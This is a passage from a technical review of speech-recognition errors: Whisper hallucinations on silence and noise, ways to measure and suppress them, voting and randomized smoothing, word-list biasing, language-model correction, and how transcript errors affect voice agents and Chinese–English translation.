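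Barański and colleagues deliberately chose difficult audio and warn that the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated on 23.8% of the selected segments, or about 860. Those alone make up 1.5% of all segments in the collection, so the rate for the whole collection is at least that high.

Nvidia's Parakeet, a transducer, hallucinated on 33.7% of the selected segments, so moving through the audio frame by frame offers limited protection when people are speaking. It rarely looped, though, and ten phrases made up 83% of its hallucinations.

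Zolkepli reports that all three OpenAI models tested wrote words for every one of 4,421 real clips without speech, though the detailed results give 99.9% for large-v3. The clips came from a pool that Zolkepli had assembled by looking for failures, mostly with large-v3, so the result is weak evidence of how often that model hallucinates on new audio. It does suggest that the errors are systematic, meaning that audio that has caused a hallucination once will almost always cause one again if resent. A voice activity detector, a program that estimates whether anyone is speaking, had classified the clips as speech-free, so a few may contain faint voices that it missed.

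| Source | Audio | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Careless Whisper* | Over 13,000 clips of speech | Whole invented phrases or sentences | About 1% |
| Tay and colleagues | 318 very short English utterances | Hallucination according to a language model | 20.5–38.5% |
| Barański and colleagues | 3,611 segments chosen for disagreement | Any text without a matching sound | 21.4–43.8% |
| Borodin and colleagues | 630 clips without speech | Any letter | 74.3–99.7% (Whisper models) |
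| Zolkepli | 4,421 speech-free clips from a pool of failures | Any word | 99.9–100% |

The rate can change greatly with the choice of audio alone. Zolkepli searched for loops and for words written over non-speech, and found such errors in 4,376 of 8,000 clips of unsorted YouTube sound but in only one of 8,000 clips of carefully prepared read speech. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. On 42 clips of room tone, large-v3 wrote words for 61.9%, but the figure rises to 100% if a lone full stop counts.

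Decoding settings can matter as much. On environmental sounds from the FSD50K collection, Zolkepli found words in 89.9% of large-v3's transcripts, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found text in only 21.35%. The second study kept Whisper's built-in filter on, which discards a transcript when the model puts the probability of no speech above 0.6. The two studies also used different selections of clips. The 21.35% figure may be unreliable, because the paper gives exactly the same figure for the small Whisper model.

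### Telling invention from mishearing

The annotators for HALAS compared each transcript with the recording and ignored the reference. They treated wrong words that resembled the sounds as mishearings. Atwany and colleagues quote two transcripts that show the difference. One recogniser turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", which has a WER of 75% but clearly follows the sound. Another transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you.", which doesn't resemble the sound.

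WER is a poor guide to hallucination because it doesn't distinguish invented words from misheard ones. In HALAS, hallucinations occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, which could be one invented word in a sentence of 16. On very short Japanese utterances, by contrast, Whisper large-v3 had the highest error rate of the seven systems in WildASR, 154.1%, but the lowest share of hallucinated transcripts, 9.4%. A few very long outputs would produce this pattern, because each adds many wrong characters but counts as only one transcript.

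Atwany and colleagues therefore proposed the hallucination error rate (HER), which WildASR also uses:

$$\mathrm{HER} = \frac{\text{utterances labelled as hallucinations}}{\text{all utterances}}$$

They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to compare each of the recogniser's outputs with the reference and label it as a hallucination, another kind of error or correct. This is much cheaper than human annotation, but GPT-4o mini receives only the text and has to guess from the spelling whether two phrases sound alike. For example, it labelled "What about Erasmus?" as a hallucination where the speaker had said "probably i i had asthma". A human annotator agreed, but "Erasmus" could well be a mishearing of "asthma".

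A definition of hallucination can also depend on meaning rather than sound. Tay and colleagues call it a hallucination when a recogniser writes "no I can't" for "no I can", because the error reverses the meaning. HALAS's annotators would probably have called it a mishearing, because the two phrases sound nearly the same.

On a sample of difficult transcripts, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. All the natural examples had a WER above 60%, so the check does not cover hallucinations at low WER, where the measure would be most useful.

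HALAS allows a stricter test. On its 745 test recordings, GPT-4o mini found 62.6% of Whisper large-v3's hallucinations, but only 30.1% of the transcripts it flagged contained one. It therefore flagged about 2.1 times as many transcripts as actually contained hallucinations (62.6 / 30.1). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found 35.7%, and half of the transcripts it flagged contained one, so it flagged only about 0.7 times as many. The published accuracy implies that the true rate was about 15.5%. An HER based on GPT-4o mini would have been about 32%, and one based on Gemini about 11%. The two judges' rates clearly aren't interchangeable, though they might still rank recognisers in a similar order.

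### Removing invented text without losing speech

Deleting known hallucinated phrases is safe only if something else has already established that nobody was speaking, because real speech can contain the same phrases. Hallucinations are repetitive, so a blocklist could catch many of them. In HALAS, the ten most frequent phrases of each model made up 55% of its hallucinations on average, but they included "okay", "thank you" and "yeah", which people often say. On Zolkepli's speech-free clips, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry in a list of 40,891 known hallucinations. On clips with speech, roughly a fifth of outputs also matched.

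A voice activity detector can do this before the audio reaches the recogniser. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared it with a method of their own that changes Whisper's internal representations. They collected the decoder's internal vectors for non-speech clips that led to invented text and for others that didn't, and calculated the main directions in which the two groups differed. During transcription, they removed the part of each vector h that lay along those directions:

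$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

The rows of B are the directions, four for large-v3, and α sets how much of them to remove. Removing them raises Whisper's estimate that a clip contains no speech, so the built-in filter discards more transcripts. The "gated" version removes them only when that estimate is already above a low threshold.

The table shows the results for large-v3. The second column gives the share of clips with invented text, averaged over three collections of non-speech sounds. The last two columns give figures for the cleaner and harder halves of LibriSpeech.

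| Remedy | Invented text | WER on speech | Speech clips discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in filter only | 47.2% | 4.06% / 5.87% | 0.04% / 0% |
| Phrase blocklist | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Voice activity detector | 5.2% | 2.67% / 4.74% | 0% / 0% |
| Gated change | 4.1% | 6.17% / 6.57% | 2.86% / 1.40% |
| Change applied to all clips | 0.9% | 12.95% / 13.13% | 10.50% / 11.47% |

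Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala call the gated version a favourable trade-off, partly because it needs no extra program. The voice activity detector looks better for most purposes on these numbers, because the gated version removes about one more hallucination per 100 noise clips than the detector does, but discards one to three of every 100 spoken sentences. Part of the difference in WER may come from the detector's software, WhisperX, which runs Whisper differently.

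How a system uses the detector also matters. Borodin and colleagues tested Whisper turbo on 40 long recordings with gaps between stretches of speech. It invented 62.0 words per minute of gap when the gaps were left unchanged and 81.2 when they were muted, probably because silence itself triggers hallucinations. Extracting each stretch of speech and transcribing it separately reduced the rate to 4.7 and lowered the WER from 7.4% to 4.5%. But a detector that ends a segment too early cuts off speech, which causes other hallucinations, and clean audiobooks are an easy test of whether it misses quiet speakers.

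Another approach is to make the end marker more likely by adding a constant to its score. Borodin and colleagues evaluated this on the small Whisper model with 300 clips without speech and 300 with speech, none of which they had used to develop the method. A constant of 5 reduced invented text from 32.5 to 10.1 words per minute of non-speech. It also raised the number of deleted words from 1.6 to 17.6 per minute of speech. They combine the two in a cost

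$$C = F + \kappa D$$

where F is the rate of invented words, D the rate of deleted words, and κ the weight of a deletion. The constant pays off if κ is below (32.5 − 10.1)/(17.6 − 1.6), or 1.4.

Whether the constant helps depends on how much of what the device hears is speech and how harmful each kind of error is. For dictation with equal amounts of speech and silence, the constant does more harm than good if deleting a word is more than 1.4 times as harmful as inventing one. If the device hears nine minutes of noise for every minute of speech, that threshold rises to nearly 13 times.

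The losses can also affect some speakers more than others. In a stronger intervention, Borodin and colleagues retrained the part of the model that scores the end marker, which cut the share of noise clips with invented text from 91.7% to 3.3%. But the retrained model returned an empty transcript for 8.0% of clean speech clips, 38.7% of accented clips and 42.7% of clips with a low signal-to-noise ratio. The researchers advise against using the intervention at that setting.

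Training a recogniser on non-speech with empty transcripts has a similar side effect. Zolkepli examined the Malay version of turbo, whose developers had trained it this way. It was less likely than the original to write anything, whether or not someone was speaking. It wrote words on 9.3% of environmental sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original, but it also recovered only 41.1% of phrases from the list of known hallucinations when a synthetic voice spoke them, compared with 68.0%.

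To reduce invented text, Zolkepli added training clips in which a synthetic voice says the phrases that the model tends to invent. Across 33 pairs of models that differed only in these clips, the clips reduced invented text in 31 and improved recovery of the spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words on 47.8% of the 4,421 speech-free clips instead of 99.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases instead of 69.8%. Zolkepli picked it using the same benchmark, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new audio. Its average CER over 58 languages also rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. The English results alone would hardly have shown this, because WER on LibriSpeech rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%.

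## Can voting or context correct the remaining errors?

If an error appears on one attempt and not on the next, transcribing the recording several times and keeping the words that most of the transcripts share may remove it. Correcting an error that recurs every time requires information from outside the sound, such as the names in the user's address book. Both approaches remove some errors, but both can also turn a correct transcript into a wrong one.

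### Voting word by word

Voting on whole transcripts works only for very short utterances. If each word in a 20-word utterance is transcribed correctly in 90% of attempts, independently of the others, only 12% of transcripts are entirely correct, and most of the wrong ones differ from each other. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) found that 100 noisy copies of an utterance typically gave 100 different transcripts.

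The usual solution is ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction), which the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 for combining different recognisers. ROVER starts with one transcript and aligns the others to it one at a time, with as few edits as possible. This produces a row of positions, each holding one word or a gap from every transcript. At position i, ROVER keeps the word with the most votes among the K transcripts:

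$$\hat{w}_i = \arg\max_w \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(w_i^k = w)$$

The indicator is 1 if transcript k has the word w at that position and 0 otherwise. A gap can also win, in which case ROVER writes nothing there. In this made-up example, all three transcripts contain an error but the vote is correct:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript 1 | take | two | tablets | at | eleven |
| Transcript 2 | take | ten | tablets | at | seven |
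| Transcript 3 | take | two | tablets | – | seven |
| Vote | take | two | tablets | at | seven |

*MOVER* (2025) attributes ROVER's success to different recognisers making different errors. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) gives an example with three recognisers of different design, which passed seven, six and four of nine acceptance tests. A vote between the best two passed eight. It failed only the hallucination test, because on a handful of 500 clips the second recogniser output words where the first had correctly output nothing. With two voters, every disagreement is a tie, and the system settled ties by comparing the recognisers' confidence in each word, so a word hallucinated with high confidence can be chosen over a correct empty output.

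### Voting over noisy copies of one recording

Olivier and Raj applied ROVER to a single recogniser as part of randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial attacks. The defender adds different random noise to each of several copies of the recording, transcribes each copy and takes a vote among the transcripts. The random noise is much louder than the attacker's perturbation, so with the noise added, an attacked recording and a clean one are almost the same to the recogniser.

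They used 16 copies and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.01 or 0.02. The weaker noise gave most utterances an SNR of 10 to 14 dB. Their main recogniser, an older CTC model called DeepSpeech2, had a WER of 9.7% on clean audiobooks. With σ = 0.01, its WER on single noisy copies was 27%, and voting reduced this to 20%. Using 32 copies did not reduce it further. Training the recogniser briefly on noisy speech helped much more, lowering the WER to 11% for single copies and 9% with voting. At this noise level, the defence therefore did not reduce accuracy on clean speech. With σ = 0.02, the trained version had a WER of 12%.

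The next table shows the WER on 100 utterances under untargeted attacks with full access to the model. The attacks get stronger from left to right, and the researchers capped each WER at 100%.

| | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise training, one copy, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 30% | 46% | 57% | 82% |
| Noise training, 16 votes, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% |
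| Noise training, one copy, σ = 0.02 | 19% | 35% | 46% | 64% | 77% |
| Noise training, 16 votes, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% |

The defence clearly helps against weak attacks, but voting adds very little to this benefit. A single noisy copy gives almost the same WER under attack as 16 votes. Voting mainly recovers some of the accuracy lost on clean speech because of the added noise.

The attacks on the defended models were adaptive, meaning that the attacker knew about the defence and averaged over 16 draws of the random noise when designing the perturbation. An ordinary attack, which ignored the defence, did less damage. At 35 dB, the voting system with σ = 0.02 had a WER of 29% under the ordinary attack and 34% under the adaptive one. At 25 dB, the figures were 54% and 60%. Testing with only ordinary attacks therefore makes the defence look somewhat better than it is.

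The defence also made targeted attacks easier to hear. The attacker needed a perturbation at an SNR of 27 dB to make the undefended model write a chosen sentence. Against the trained defence with σ = 0.02, the attacker needed about nine times the amplitude, at an SNR of 8 dB.

### How much smoothing can guarantee

Most defences have only test results to support them, but randomised smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that a noisy copy gives a transcript within some chosen WER of a sentence s with probability p, where p is more than one half. Olivier and Raj prove that this probability stays above one half for every perturbation whose length (the square root of the sum of its squared samples) is less than

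$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

By a rough calculation, the guarantee covers only very weak perturbations. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.013. A two-second utterance has 32,000 samples, so the smoothing noise has a length of about 0.01 × √32,000, or 1.8. The guarantee therefore covers only perturbations at least about 43 dB weaker than the smoothing noise. If that noise is at an SNR of 12 dB, the guarantee applies only to attacks at an SNR of 55 dB or more, while the weakest attack in the table was at 35 dB. The defence may still work against stronger attacks, but this is not guaranteed. Estimating p would also take tens of thousands of transcriptions per utterance, which Olivier and Raj considered infeasible.

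Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, briefly tried smoothing on the base version of Whisper. With σ = 0.02, it reduced the WER under an attack at 35 dB from 90.3% to 35.6%, but nearly tripled the WER on clean speech, from 3.4% to 9.6%. With stronger noise, both rates were higher, at 37.6% under attack and 18.9% on clean speech. The increase in errors on clean speech is a serious drawback for a recogniser that is seldom attacked.

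*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that such a guarantee covers only small changes to the representation that receives the noise, whether that is the waveform or features such as the log-mel columns. A waveform guarantee would probably not cover the attack by Liao and colleagues, which alters speech without relying on a small amount of added noise.

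### Why errors that recur survive a vote

Suppose a recogniser gets a word wrong in 20% of attempts and always writes the same wrong word. If five attempts are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} 0.2^j\, 0.8^{5-j} \approx 0.058$$

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. But if the recogniser gets the same 20% of utterances wrong on every attempt and the rest right, voting leaves the error rate at 20%.

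Real recognisers are probably in between. In the middle column below, 10% of utterances always fail and each of the others fails in one attempt out of nine, so the overall failure rate is again 20%.

| | Independent errors | Half recurring | All recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt is wrong | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of five is wrong | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| Transcript is wrong when all five agree | 0.1% | 16.7% | 20% |

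The last row shows why agreement is weak evidence of correctness. Five identical transcripts would be wrong only about once in a thousand cases if errors were independent, but if half of the errors recur, they are wrong in one case out of six, hardly better than a single attempt. Agreement mostly rules out errors that vary between attempts, so an operator who doesn't know how many errors recur can't tell how reliable an agreed transcript is.

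Voting can also make errors more frequent. If a recognizer outputs the wrong word in 60% of attempts on an utterance, a majority vote over five attempts is wrong 68% of the time.

Homophone errors usually belong in the right-hand column. When a user says "call Sara" and the prior makes "Sarah" more likely, transcribing 16 noisy copies will normally produce 16 votes for "Sarah". Magoshi and colleagues, ignoring tone, counted just over half of the substitutions in their best Mandarin system as homophones. Repeated transcription would probably leave most of those errors uncorrected.

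For near-homophones, smoothing can even create errors. In the earlier example, the acoustic evidence from a clear recording of "fifteen" outweighed a prior of five to one for "fifty". If the added noise reduces that evidence to three to one, the prior will outweigh it, most copies will be transcribed as "fifty", and the vote will replace a correct number with a wrong one.

Voting among different recognisers has a better chance, because their priors may differ. But recognisers trained on similar text will probably agree on the common spelling of a name.

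### Disagreement as an error detector

Even if voting can't determine the right word, differences between transcripts show where the recogniser's output is uncertain. A system could highlight those words for an editor or ask the user to confirm them. Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues tested this in *Pisets* (2026) on seven Russian lecture recordings of 20 to 40 minutes each. They ran Whisper on the original audio and on a version stretched by 33%, which also lowered the pitch, and marked the words that differed. They also compared Whisper's transcript with a second recogniser's.

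Neither comparison reliably beat the simpler method of flagging words to which Whisper had given a low probability. Flagging about 5% of words caught 35% of the errors, so a flagged word was seven times as likely to be wrong as the average word. That would save an editor a lot of time, but it leaves 65% of the errors unflagged. The count also excludes words that Whisper left out of the transcript, which can't be flagged. The test used only seven recordings, so it may have been too small to show a modest advantage for one method. Bondarenko and colleagues list homophones and similar-sounding words as a weakness of their system.

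In *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation*, Lei, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated many more variants, with 28 transcripts per utterance before removing duplicates. They made six altered versions of the audio by changing the pitch, and also slowed the speech in three of them. They then transcribed all seven versions, including the original, four times each, once with the normal recogniser and three times with small random changes to its weights.

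In a preliminary test with Whisper, Lei and colleagues kept only those changes to the audio that lowered the WER for at least 20% of utterances. A slightly altered copy is thus quite often better than the original, but the system has to recognise when it is. For this, they scored each transcript with a program that predicts its WER and a measure of how well the text matches the audio, rather than using the amount of disagreement. They kept an altered version only if it improved on the original by a sufficient margin.

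The aim was to find training material for accented English without paying for human transcripts. A wav2vec 2.0 recogniser had a WER of 12.03% on Indian-accented speech before training. The table shows the results after training on different material.

| Training material | Utterances | WER |
|---|---|---|
| All machine transcripts | 30,000 | 12.52% |
| Selected machine transcripts | 1,519 | 10.91% |
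| Human transcripts | 30,000 | 10.45% |

The selection clearly found better transcripts in this case, but the same recogniser barely improved, from 15.31% to 15.19%, when the training material came from different speakers and accents. In another experiment, with equal amounts of training audio, selecting utterances on which three different recognisers agreed led to a WER of 16.99% to 17.06%. Scoring the ordinary transcripts, without altered copies, led to 16.91%. Agreement was thus almost as useful as the scores for choosing training data. However, some undetected errors are acceptable in a training set but may not be in a spoken command.

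Detectors that rely on the recogniser's own uncertainty miss errors it makes with high confidence. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) reports that this happens even in clean recordings. A detector trained specifically to find errors did better, but still missed almost half of the misrecognised words in one of its two tasks. It caught 52.26% on average, compared with 41.57% for an uncertainty measure set to the same false-alarm rate.

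### Choosing from a list of candidates

For errors that recur, a system can try changing the prior. Many recognisers can return several high-scoring transcripts, called an N-best list, and a stronger language model can then choose among them. A common way to score a candidate W for audio X is

$$\text{score}(W) = \log P(X \mid W) + \lambda \log P_{\mathrm{LM}}(W)$$

where λ sets the weight of the language model. Exact homophones have the same first term, so the language model decides between them. If the conversation has been about cooking, it can prefer "thyme" to "time". If nothing in the conversation favours either spelling, it will pick the more common one again.

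Rescoring can only choose a word that appears on the list. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit for West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the Netherlands. The recogniser had a WER of 13.5% on public test recordings. Always picking the best of five candidates would have lowered it to 9.6%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 lowered it only to 12.1% when asked to choose, and left 83.7% of the sentences unchanged.

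Rescoring can also be combined with voting. *Microphone Array Geometry Independent Multi-Talker Distant ASR* (2025) describes a system for meetings and dinner parties that fed ROVER the original transcripts, the rescored ones, or both. Rescored transcripts alone worked best on two of the four datasets and the combination on the other two, so the best choice has to be found by testing.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Training Strategies and Model Robustness of Low-Rank Adaptation for Language Modeling*, showed how sensitive rescoring can be to the wording of the candidates. They used the language model BERT to rescore Whisper's candidates for English audiobooks, then repeated the test after replacing words in the candidates with words that sound alike, such as "your" for "you're". Their measure of robustness, NPRR, is based on the gap Δ between the WER of the chosen candidates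 and the lowest WER possible with that list:

$$\mathrm{NPRR} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{perturbed}} - \Delta_{\text{original}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}}}$$

One version of BERT was adapted to the task with LoRA, which trained only 0.27% as many parameters as full training. Perturbing all the candidates raised its WER from 4.78% to 6.27%, which is worse than the 6.17% that BERT scored on the original lists without any adaptation. The gap grew from 1.35 to 2.87 points, an NPRR of 113%. With full training, the WER rose only from 4.87% to 5.37%, and the NPRR was 41%.

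The lowest possible WER fell slightly, so the lists still contained equally good candidates, and the problem was in choosing among them. This drop is surprising if the researchers replaced half of the words in every candidate, as they describe. Perhaps many of the replacements were identical to the original words. Whatever the explanation, a rescoring model that works well with one recogniser needs retesting when the recogniser changes.

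*Read What You Hear* (2026) instead uses a speech synthesiser to check each candidate against the recording. This could help reject fluent candidates that don't match the sound. It is unlikely to help with exact homophones, because a synthesiser would pronounce them alike.

### Supplying names and terms

The most direct way to correct the prior is to give the recogniser a list of unusual words to expect. A phone can supply the user's contacts, and a hospital its list of drugs. Suppose that "Sarah" is nine times as likely as "Sara", and that the recogniser multiplies the odds of every listed name by 20. If only "Sara" is on the list, the odds become 20 to 9 in its favour, and the recogniser correctly chooses it every time. If both names are on the list, the two boosts cancel and the recogniser chooses "Sarah" again.

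*How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) compares two methods of adding a word list to Whisper large-v2 with three systems built on language models, which received the words in their prompt. One Whisper method, which the paper calls A, searches the list for a relevant entry and uses only the best match. The other, B, adds every listed word to the vocabulary as a single token. The table shows the error rate on rare words in YouTube recordings.

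| System | No list | Only the words spoken | Plus 250 other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, method A | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Whisper, method B | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

Method B removed 88% of the errors on listed words, and worked almost as well when the list included 250 irrelevant words. The systems with prompts did well when the list contained only words from the utterance, but lost much of the benefit when it was longer. They also did better with words near the start of the prompt. In real use, nobody knows in advance exactly which rare words the user will say, so the last column is more realistic.

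The overall WER changes much less because rare words make up a small share of the text. It fell from 5.79% to 4.86% with method B and a perfect list. *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) found the same pattern with another system. The cassette experiment by Cochran and colleagues found no detectable gain from supplying names and local vocabulary, but small effects on the overall WER are hard to detect, so the names themselves may still have been transcribed more accurately.

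Supplied words can also appear in the transcript when nobody said them. Huber and Waibel tested this on recordings of company earnings calls, using a list of 250 words from other recordings that left out any the speaker used. With method B, the error rate on rare words rose from 18.7% to 29.0%, and the overall WER from 13.5% to 16.0%. Most of the extra errors were insertions of listed words. With method A, the overall WER rose only to 14.3%. If a user calls someone who isn't in the address book, a phone that strongly favors the listed names could dial the wrong person.

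Filtering the list first recovers much of the loss for systems with prompts. Huber and Waibel played each recording to Qwen3-Omni and asked whether each listed word occurred in it. The filter kept 94% to 99% of the relevant words. With 250 irrelevant words on the list, it cut Qwen3-ASR's error rate on rare words in the harder audiobooks from 21.1% to 10.6%. But it requires a separate query for each word, and it presumably can't distinguish "Sara" from "Sarah" either.

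### Letting a language model rewrite the transcript

A language model can also write a corrected transcript instead of choosing from the list, which allows it to restore words that all the candidates missed. In one of Hao and colleagues' examples, a Frisian speaker said that there were only ("mar") about twenty people at an information evening. The five candidates had "mat", "moat" or "hat" in place of "mar", but GPT-5.1 produced the whole sentence correctly.

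On the public Frisian recordings, rewriting with GPT-5.1 reduced the WER from 13.5% to 8.9%, lower than the best possible choice from the candidates would give. GPT-5.1 might have seen some of those sentences in training, so a second test used new recordings of 203 sentences that were not available online. There the WER fell from 21.1% to 13.8%. GPT-5.1 improved the transcripts of 54.9% of the recordings and made 7.5% worse. The second test had only four speakers, all men, but it suggests that the gains didn't depend on memorised text. The choice of language model matters a lot, since the smaller Qwen3-8B, without extra training, raised the WER on the public recordings to between 13.8% and 14.4%.

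GPT-5.1 corrected 1,751 errors in the public recordings, left 2,115 and introduced 422 new ones. This was a good trade because the original transcripts contained so many errors. If a corrector fixes a share r of the errors and damages a share d of the correct words, it lowers the error rate e only if

$$r e > d(1 - e), \quad \text{that is,} \quad e > \frac{d}{r + d}$$

In the Frisian test, r was 45% and d about 1.7%, so the corrector breaks even at an error rate of about 3.6%. The best English recognisers make fewer errors than that on read speech. The values of r and d wouldn't be exactly the same with a different recogniser, but the calculation shows why a corrector that helps a weak recogniser can harm a strong one.

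Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found this with Mandarin homophones. Their system masks suspicious words in a transcript and uses a language model to suggest two alternatives. A second language model scores how natural each version sounds, and the system keeps the original unless an alternative is sufficiently better. The table shows the character error rate on the homophones before and after correction, with an average weighted by the number of occurrences in the last row.

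| Written form | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 6.43% → 5.07% | 2.19% → 3.42% |
| Uncommon | 24.74% → 20.39% | 13.56% → 12.85% |
| All | 8.7% → 7.0% | 3.6% → 4.6% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the gains on uncommon forms, but common forms appear seven times as often in the test. For Qwen3-ASR, the stronger recogniser, the added errors on common forms outweighed those gains, and the overall error rate rose by more than a quarter. Some of its remaining errors involve alternative spellings of the same word, such as 部份 and 部分, so the scores slightly overstate the problem. Simply telling a language model to watch out for homophones also raised the error rate, from 3.60% to 3.70%.

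Even on uncommon forms, the system flagged about half of the homophones in Qwen3-ASR's transcripts but corrected only 8.94% of the wrong ones. A naturalness score suits this task poorly because the speaker may have meant an uncommon word. Puns are an extreme case, since the joke depends on the unexpected spelling. On 80 synthetic clips of Mandarin wordplay, guidelines about how such jokes work lowered the key-word error rate only from 15.21% to 13.88%.

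Training can also cause unnecessary corrections. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2025) reports that correctors trained on very noisy recordings changed accurate transcripts and failed to fix wrong ones. The researchers had to leave out the noisiest recordings when training the comparison methods.

A rewrite can also contain whole phrases that nobody said, and readers may not notice them because the text is fluent. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) confirmed this problem with simple prompts. It proposes checking for errors before any rewriting and verifying the answer afterwards. This should protect many correct transcripts, but it depends on the detector, which is unlikely to flag a mistaken "Sarah" if the recogniser gave the name high confidence and the sentence reads well.

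## Which transcript errors change what a system does, and which measures show it?

Suppose a bank customer tells a voice agent "um do not cancel card four". One recogniser leaves out "um" and another leaves out "not". Each drops one of the six words, so both have a WER of 17%.

A typical voice agent identifies the intent, which is the action the user wants, and the slots, which are the values that action needs. It then calls a tool, such as the bank's card-cancelling function. If a customer says "do not cancel card four", the agent should not call a tool. But if the transcript reads "um do cancel card four", the agent extracts the intent "cancel card" and a slot with the value 4, and the tool cancels a card the customer wanted to keep. The faulty transcript looks like an ordinary request, so it gives the agent no sign of an error.

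A normaliser that removes fillers would lower the first WER to zero and raise the second to 20%. But if the customer had said "please" instead of "um", the two transcripts would still have the same WER.

### Sound-alike words in voice commands

Researchers can study this stage without audio by changing the transcript directly. In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) replaced up to three words in each voice command with words that sound alike. They took the replacements from a pronouncing dictionary, left certain key words unchanged, and discarded any version that a similarity program rated too far from the original. The table shows three models' results before and after the replacements on MASSIVE, a public collection of voice-assistant commands. Slot F1 combines the share of slots the model found with the share of its answers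 that were correct.

| Model | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| JointBERT, a conventional classifier | 90.2% → 70.8% | 80.5% → 42.3% |
| GPT-2, trained for the task | 85.5% → 67.7% | 65.1% → 27.5% |
| LLaMA-7B, trained for the task | 89.2% → 74.3% | 79.4% → 47.0% |

Performance fell much more on slots than on intents. Replacing words with synonyms lowered LLaMA's slot F1 only from 80.8% to 72.9%, probably because a synonym still fits the sentence, whereas a similar-sounding word can turn part of a name or time into an unrelated word.

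These models are old, and the substitutions were harsher than most real errors. A recogniser's language prior would rule out many of the odd phrases that random replacement produces. Qiang and colleagues recovered 47% of the lost intent accuracy and 62% of the lost slot F1 by training LLaMA on altered copies of the commands and penalising differences between its outputs for a copy and for the original.

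A transcript error can send a command to the wrong application. In one example, "Give me more lite" should make a smart lamp brighter. When "me more" became "mi moore", the model sent the command to the email application and looked for a contact called "mi moore". Intent accuracy counts this error the same as choosing the wrong action for the lamp, so the table doesn't show how often commands go to the wrong application.

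Assistants that open apps by spoken name have a similar weakness. If one app is called "Sara's Kitchen" and another "Sarah's Kitchen", the recogniser will usually write the spelling with the higher prior probability, so most requests for either app will open the same one. A developer could exploit this by choosing a name that sounds like a popular app's, provided the recogniser usually writes the new spelling.

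### Homophones in machine translation

Some of the earlier evidence comes from Chinese–English translation. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Joint Textual and Phonetic Embedding*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) replaced Mandarin words with others that have the same pronunciation apart from tone. They scored the translations out of 100 with BLEU, which compares word sequences with those in human translations. A standard model scored 45.97 on the original text, 41.33 when each word with a homophone had a 10% chance of being replaced, and 37.11 when the chance was 20%.

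Changing a single character could ruin a translation. The model correctly translated a report that 109 people had been found dead. After Liu and colleagues replaced 有 (yǒu, "have") with 又 (yòu, "again"), the 109 people became "the hpv" in the translation.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Homophone Noise for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, found a much larger drop on the same test set, from 44.84 to 32.39, with 10% noise. Part of the difference may come from how the two teams counted noise. Only about 55% of the words in Liu and colleagues' training data had homophones, so their 10% chance of replacement probably changed fewer than 10% of all words.

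A homophone error leaves the pronunciation intact, and a translation system can make use of that. Liu and colleagues represented each word by a mixture of two vectors, one for the written word and one for its pronunciation:

$$v = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{word}} + \beta\,v_{\text{sound}}$$

With β = 1, the system ignores spelling, so homophone errors can't affect it, but it scored 45.6 on clean text, no better than the standard model. The best value tested was β = 0.95, with which the system scored 48.91 on clean text and 45.71 with the lower level of noise.

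Qin and colleagues instead trained a detector to find characters that seemed wrong for their context and replaced them with their pronunciation in Latin letters. They tested this on 850 real transcripts from a Chinese recogniser, each with at least one homophone error. The standard model scored 28.56 and theirs scored 40.89. One transcript of the Chinese for "listen to the doctor's advice" had 一生 ("a lifetime") instead of 医生 ("doctor"), both pronounced yīshēng. An earlier method produced "Suggestions on life", while theirs recovered the word "doctor".

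### Which errors damage a translation most?

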